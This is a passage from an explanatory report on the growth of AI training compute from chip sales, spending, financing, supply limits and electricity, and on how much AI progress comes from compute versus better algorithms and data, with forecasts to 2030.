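If developers had spent the same amount on every record-setting run, training compute would have grown only as fast as compute per dollar, which has risen by an estimated 35–50% a year for chips. Cottier and colleagues' rate rises to about 70% a year when it includes the gain from switching to numbers with fewer bits, but developers cannot repeat that switch indefinitely.

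If training compute had grown by 35–70% a year, it would have increased between 5-fold and 15-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, instead of 1,700-fold. The largest training run of mid-2025 would have used at most about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. Developers could have increased compute faster by spending the same amount on each new cluster and making each training run longer than the last. Compute would then have roughly doubled each year, but only until runs reached their maximum useful length, and the cost of each run would still have risen.

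Even these rates may be too high, because AI companies' growing orders helped pay for the development of better chips. Still, they imply a doubling time of 16 to 28 months, almost the same as the 17 to 29 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period before 2010. If budgets had stayed constant, training compute would probably have kept growing at about the same pace as it had since the 1950s.

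## Chip production, spending and electricity, 2022 to 2026

AI developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved, mainly by using more chips for longer. They could do this only because manufacturers made far more AI chips every year and investors paid for them. Neither chip production nor spending can keep growing this fast for decades, so the supply of chips limits how long the growth in AI compute can last.

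### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, Epoch divides revenue from computing hardware by the average price of a chip. A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allows a partial check. He said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion for these chips, so either the average price was nearer $30,000 or Huang rounded his figures heavily.

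Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. You et al. attribute about $12 billion of Broadcom's 2025 revenue to TPUs. They estimate the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000/(1 − 0.6), or $2,500.

The estimate for Amazon by You and colleagues is the weakest. They found about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips at two data centers serving Anthropic, assumed these were roughly half the total, and arrived at 2.5 million. Amazon has since said it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Chips awaiting installation may explain some of the difference. Even if the whole difference is an error, it amounts to only about 4% of the world's AI compute, because a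 Trainium2 is about two-thirds as powerful as an H100.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most individual estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed with 8-bit numbers and does not subtract retired chips.

### The stock of chips and yearly sales

The January 2026 figure of 15 million H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which used Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) added later sales and estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Only 12 million to 16 million of these were probably running by then, because installation takes time.

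The stock is the total of all past sales, so it could triple in 2025 even though sales grew only 2.7-fold. The table's 2024 values are calculated backwards from those figures, and its values after 2025 assume that sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Stock at year's end | Growth in sales | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 7 million | | |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 2.7 times | 3.0 times |
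| 2026 (assumed) | 33 million | 53 million | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 2027 (assumed) | 83 million | 137 million | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |

The stock's growth rate falls even though sales keep growing at the same rate, because each new year's sales were much larger than those of the early years. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to the figure this calculation gives.

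### Whether growth has slowed

Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By November its published figure was 2.5 a year. The rates differ mainly because the first trend starts in 2022 and the second in 2024. Epoch AI fitted both to quarterly sales, although the descriptions suggest that the higher rate is for the stock of computing capacity and the lower one for sales.

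The fall from 3.3 to 2.5 therefore reflects a real slowdown, but most of it had happened by 2024. Nvidia's quarterly sales barely grew during 2022, from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. After the release of ChatGPT, companies rushed to buy H100s, and total sales rose almost sixfold, from 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. The rate of 3.3 averages a flat year, a surge and a period of slower growth, so it doesn't describe any of them well. Epoch AI also changed how it models the prices of AMD's and Google's chips in 2026, but it reports that this had only a minor effect.

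There is less evidence of a further slowdown since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of one, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales by July 2026. Meanwhile, the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful models accounted for the rest of the increase.

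### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Companies that own AI chips rent many of them to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

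| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 31% of all those sold. That was 38% of the chips running if 16 million were running, and about half if 12 million were. The rest served smaller AI developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram.

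The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, only 6% lower. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to understate Anthropic's size.

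### How one developer can outgrow the world

OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, its compute grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

A developer can grow faster than the world by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This increased Anthropic's compute without adding a single chip to the world's stock. If a developer has a share *s* of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor *a* each year while the world's grows by a factor *b*, its share after *t* years is

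*s* × (*a*/*b*)^*t*

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years, 84% after five and 100% after 5.6. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it after 3.4 years. Once they had all of it, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply.

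The same limit applies to training runs. A developer can devote a larger share of its chips to its largest run and rent a larger share of the world's chips, but neither share can exceed 100%.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This includes data centers and chips, but also unrelated items such as warehouses. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they would spend up to about $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

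Spending explains more than half of the growth in chip sales. Capital spending by these four companies and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the annual growth factor for chip sales since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57% of that growth and better value for 43%, assuming that chips take a steady share of capital spending.

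The companies' operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, grew more slowly than their capital spending, at about 23% a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that total capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. But The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that both companies' free cash flow had already turned negative.

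The $3 trillion in that title is Bloomberg's count of future spending that the four companies and Oracle had committed to. It includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not directly comparable to a year's capital spending.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a data center at once but subtracts the cost from its profits over many years. All five companies were still profitable in mid-2026, but they needed outside money to keep increasing their investment. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. The companies were also raising money through large leasing deals, according to FactSet (2026).

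### Borrowing against future demand

Lenders also finance computing for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPUs. Investors lend the money to a company set up for the deal, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

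If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of loans has no such protection, would be repaid last, and pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute, since investors had lent so much to a young company, part of it without a guarantee.

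But Broadcom profits from selling the same TPUs. A collapse in demand for AI could simultaneously leave Anthropic unable to pay, reduce the equipment's resale value and cut Broadcom's income. The deals were also made before investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to new data centers. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make raising money by selling shares more expensive, but orders already placed will keep factories busy for some time.

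### Factories, packaging and memory

A shortage of advanced silicon, of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or of the packaging that connects them can hold up the production of AI chips.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the global supply in 2025, and the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. AI companies can therefore obtain more silicon by outbidding other buyers. If they doubled their use every year and total output stayed the same, they would need all of it in about three years. New factories would postpone that date, but they need printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

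Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC handles nearly all of this work too, and raised its capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The same four designers used more than 90% of the supply in 2025, so they could not get much more by outbidding others.

As packaging expanded, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all HBM, had effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Newer chips also use more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Some customers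 have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. A Micron executive quoted in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* called the gap between supply and demand the largest in his 25 years in the industry.

These shortages have moved from one component to another as companies expanded the supply of whichever was scarcest. Memory is the current limit, and Epoch AI expects advanced silicon to become a more serious one over the next few years.

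### Electricity and building time

The 15 million H100-equivalents in the January 2026 count would draw more than 10 GW at full load. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that, so the data centers would need more than 20 GW, which is similar to New York State's peak demand.

Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its power use grows about 1.8-fold. Five years at that rate would raise the power use of the world's AI data centers from 20 GW to roughly 370 GW by late 2030. That would be equivalent to almost three-quarters of the average output of American power stations in 2025, which was 500 GW.

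The largest sites show the same improvement in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. At those rates, compute is multiplied by 3.3 each year and power by 2.3, which implies that compute per watt rises about 43% a year.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. If chip sales grew 2.5 times a year, they would increase more than sixfold in that time, so developers have to commit money long before they know how much compute they will need. Suitable sites are also scarce, because they need permits and a large grid connection as well as land.

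Long building times make the next two years easier to predict. The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. Growth in the largest sites will therefore slow unless another company quickly expands an existing site.

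### How long spending can keep growing

Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose that it starts at exactly 1%, and that world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation. If spending grows by 70% a year, the number of years before it reaches *S*% of world output is

ln *S* / ln(1.7/1.05)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has. With chips providing 49% more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year.

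| Share of world output | Years at 70% growth a year | Years if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

If spending grew 70% a year, it would reach 5% of world output, or nearly $6 trillion a year, in early 2030. Even if the world could afford 10%, that would add only a year and a half. How long this growth can last therefore depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact ceiling.

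Faster economic growth could raise the limit on compute growth. Epoch AI argues that fourfold growth in the world's compute would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. AI would have to do so within a few years for the trend to continue to 2030.

### Forecasts to 2030

In its summary of AI trends, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI says that growth in training compute, costs and data centers appears set to continue through 2030. Some existing plans support this for the next two years. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend to finance more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The two developers had about 3.3 GW in total at the end of 2025. Adding 20 GW would multiply their power capacity sevenfold in three years, or about 1.9-fold a year. With more efficient chips,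 their compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year, which is close to the world's recent rate but well below OpenAI's fourfold growth. Both companies also have other suppliers, so their compute could grow faster than this.

Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* compiles their forecasts for the largest data-center companies.

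| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |

Analysts have been too cautious recently. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast for that year's spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). They are probably also reluctant to predict that rapid growth will continue into distant years. Still, if spending grew by 70% a year from 2026, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than five times their forecast for that year, so they would have to be wrong by far more than they were in 2026.

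Even under their forecast, the world would have much more AI compute. If compute per dollar keeps growing 49% a year and chips remain a constant share of spending, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 720 million at the end of 2030, roughly doubling every year. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 2.2 billion. Neither total subtracts retired chips.

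The higher path requires several trillion dollars a year and hundreds of gigawatts of electricity by 2030, while the lower one requires roughly 130 GW. Growth near the recent rate is plausible until about 2028, because companies have already ordered much of the equipment and started building at many of the sites. A slowdown before 2030 is more likely than not, unless AI revenue grows enough to pay for a much larger build-out.

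## How much of AI progress comes from computing power, 1980 to 2026

AI models get better when developers use more computing power. But as computing power grew over the decades, researchers also found better training methods and collected more data, so the contribution of computing power is hard to isolate.

### Why neural networks had to wait

At first neural networks lacked a good training method. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind, the perceptron, could separate two categories only if a straight line could divide them. They doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with several layers. Sejnowski (2018), in *The Deep Learning Revolution*, recalled that money and jobs then went to work on hand-written programs for a generation. In the early 1980s he and Geoffrey Hinton found a way to train more complex networks, but the method was very slow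 and worked only on toy problems.

In 2012 Hinton and two students presented AlexNet, which recognized objects in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Sejnowski, using round numbers in a lecture, said that error rates in computer vision had been falling by half a percent a year and that AlexNet cut them by 20%, the equivalent of 40 years of research. He said this advance had to wait for computers a million times faster, better learning algorithms, and far more images to learn from. His 2023 remark emphasized only the faster computers.

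The Google engineer Jeffrey Dean put more weight on computing. In 1990 he wrote an undergraduate thesis on training neural networks in parallel, convinced that 64 processors would let the networks solve more interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) concluded that they had needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, which Moore's law provided from about 2008.

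Moore's law alone cannot account for a millionfold gain in 18 years, since doubling every two years gives only a 512-fold gain. Nordhaus's faster growth rates for calculations per dollar give about 110,000-fold, if his last rate held until 2008. Graphics chips could have supplied the rest. Dean cites experiments in which graphics chips ran neural-network programs about 20 times as fast as ordinary processors in 2004 and up to 73 times as fast in 2008.

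Better methods would have helped even without faster computers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept its original size but trained it with modern methods, and it made 60% fewer errors.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied five fields in which programs have used ever more computing. For each field they collected records of performance and computing power, then fitted a line:

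performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explains.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
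| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the points.

In all five fields, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. A chess program needs ten times the computing power to gain 242 points and a hundred times to gain 484. The US weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, yet the error in its three-day forecasts fell only from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. On measures like these, exponential growth in computing power does not make progress accelerate, which weakens Sejnowski's explanation of why AI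 seemed to be speeding up.

The percentages in the last column can include progress that computing did not cause. Algorithms were improving over the same years, and the fitted line attributes to computing any improvement that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues say their figures implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use the extra power. They also mention a test in which a modern chess program, running on a single 1994 personal-computer processor, would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to do that a few years later.

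An independent estimate from Deep Blue's designers allows a rough correction for chess. They expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, which by that estimate would add 28 points a year. The programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, so computing may have supplied about three-quarters of the improvement.

Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better results, because engineers test this before they buy. For example, the weather service can let a forecast that normally takes one hour run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. This is convincing evidence that computing power matters, but it doesn't show how much. The protein and oil results are also weak, because only five of about 200 papers on protein structure had enough information about computing, and only one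 of four oil companies, BP, had usable data.

### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers have found similar regularities, called scaling laws, in the training of language models. They measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Ho and colleagues start from this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

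Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that remains however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. If developers choose the best *N* and *D* for each amount of compute *C*, the formula reduces to

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*b*)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured *b* = 0.093 and used a minimum loss of *E* = 1.9. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above that minimum. Ten times the compute multiplies the 2.0 by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the loss falls to 3.5. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 3.2. At a loss of 3.9, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely tokens. The two increases in compute reduce that number to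 34 and then 25.

Other researchers, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, found *b* = 0.154. With that exponent, ten times the compute would remove 30% of the avoidable loss instead of 19%, and halving it would take about 90 times the compute instead of about 1,700 times.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated its growth from the test results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They modified the scaling law so that each parameter and token counted for more every year, then fitted the growth rates to the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is about a threefold improvement each year.

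If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold, so it accounts for 58% of the combined improvement on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. By this method, compute contributed 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%.

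Algorithms mattered more in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms. Their share was highest in the years just after AlexNet, and compute became more important later.

More recent estimates of annual algorithmic progress vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this result and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold as its main estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023–2025, including improvements in post-training.

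Epoch AI has used the threefold rate in its calculations, such as when working out the best length for a training run. But Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, now thinks that rate is too low. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guessed tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

The uncertainty comes partly from scarce data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in one month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Another weakness is that the statistical models treat all companies as having equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower the growth rate in Ho's study by a factor of up to nine.

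### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold improvement. They trained small models with and without well-known changes, such as new ways of adjusting the weights, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

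They then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer reached an easier target with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM and a harder one with 29 times less. By their scaling law, a Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute for the harder target as for the easier one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute.

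If that pattern continues up to the scale of 2023, algorithms improved about 3,400-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes since the LSTM would give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

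The result for 2023 is an extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI, while the estimate for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10²², so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the answer greatly. But the advantage grows across the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and their explanation fits the small gains they found from individual inventions.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined the publicly known model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best-known public datasets of each year. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They judged the models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They suspect that careful data selection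 matters less for large models. They also note that most of the datasets were better selections from the same collection of web pages, so this source of progress could run out.

### Why the shares overlap

Some gains, such as the Transformer's extra advantage at large scale, need both a new design and more compute. Because such a gain would disappear if either were missing, a researcher could credit all of it to algorithms or all of it to compute. Counting it in full under both would make the two shares add up to more than 100%.

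Developers also use compute to find better algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A company with few chips can therefore test fewer ideas at a realistic size. Amodei, quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says companies find many small compute savings of about 1.2-fold, some of twofold and an occasional one of tenfold. Some of the progress that statistics attribute to algorithms therefore comes from spending on experiments.

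The statistics omit other compute entirely. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's training, so the saving looks like better software, even though someone had to train the large model first.

Improvements also overlap, so their combined saving is smaller than the product of their separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined saving of 7.9-fold from the changes they tested, whereas multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. In Patel and Han's experiment, the separate savings from data and design multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined growth rate they report, 1.57-fold a year, gives only 15-fold over six years.

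### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the ordinary model GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with roughly ten times the pre-training compute, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to their training compute.

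This looks like nearly pure algorithmic progress, but some of the computing moved from training to use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended thinking. Epoch AI roughly attributes half of that model's gain to training and half to thinking for longer. The gains also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed practically no improvement, including one in which models guess where a photograph was taken.

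Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. The largest known training run barely grew between February 2025 and mid-2026, so better methods and data probably account for more of the progress in this period than before. Compute for reinforcement learning and for running the models may also have contributed, but companies disclose too little for anyone to measure its contribution.

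### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how both kinds of progress depend on compute. They measured ability as METR does, by the length of task that a model can complete. Using logarithmic growth rates, their model has two steps:

growth in task length = *γ* × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

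growth in algorithmic efficiency = (*λ*/*β*) × growth in experiment compute

The constant *γ* describes how strongly task length responds to compute, *λ* describes how much research speeds up with more experiments, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rates of training compute and experiment compute both halve, the growth rate of task length also halves.

In this model, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by a fixed factor, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in ability as measured by task length. Ability at chess and weather forecasting doesn't grow this way. A chess rating, for example, rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Whether computing makes AI appear to accelerate therefore depends partly on how ability is measured.

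Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of different sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and tests, though the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

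These delays depend on the second step, which Whitfill and colleagues assumed but did not test. That step leaves out researchers, human or AI, so it does not allow for more or better researchers making up for a shortage of chips. If AI systems began to do research with much less compute than people need, the delays would be shorter.

### Google DeepMind's two explanations

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is rare evidence from inside a leading developer. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organizational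 investment.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different explanation in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026) gave this as the main explanation for Gemini's recovery.

Both explanations can be true. Chip companies needed 18 times the research effort to keep transistor counts growing at a steady rate, and AI developers may likewise need help from AI to keep their progress from slowing. Google had also released newer models by the time of the interview. Still, the October report is stronger evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark, because it compared progress with a measured trend and he gave no figure. AI systems that write code and run experiments also need chips, so research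 done by AI would still depend on computing power.

OpenAI's public code shows a similar change in how people work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But writing more code does not necessarily make models improve faster.

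### Dividing up the progress since 2020

A rough calculation can combine these results for leading language models. It rests on four assumptions:

- Training compute grew fivefold a year, as it did until early 2025.
- The cost of training runs grew 3.5-fold a year, and compute per dollar 1.43-fold.
- Algorithms and data together improved threefold a year.
- Doubling compute is worth as much as doubling algorithmic efficiency.

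Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grew by a factor of 1.43 × 3.5 × 3, or 15, each year. Cheaper computing accounts for ln 1.43 / ln 15, or 13%, of this growth. The table also gives the shares for slower and faster algorithmic progress.

| Cause | Algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 3-fold, with gains from scale credited to compute |
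|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 15% | 13% | 9% | 19% |
| Higher spending | 54% | 46% | 32% | 66% |
| Better algorithms and data | 30% | 41% | 59% | 15% |

The last column shows one way to account for the overlap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain for a small training run and a gain of about 3,400-fold at the scale of 2023, so 63% of the larger gain, on a logarithmic scale, appears only with more compute. The column therefore moves 63% of the algorithmic share to compute and divides that amount between cheaper computing and higher spending in the same proportion as before. This assumes that a result for 2012–2023 also holds for the years since 2020.

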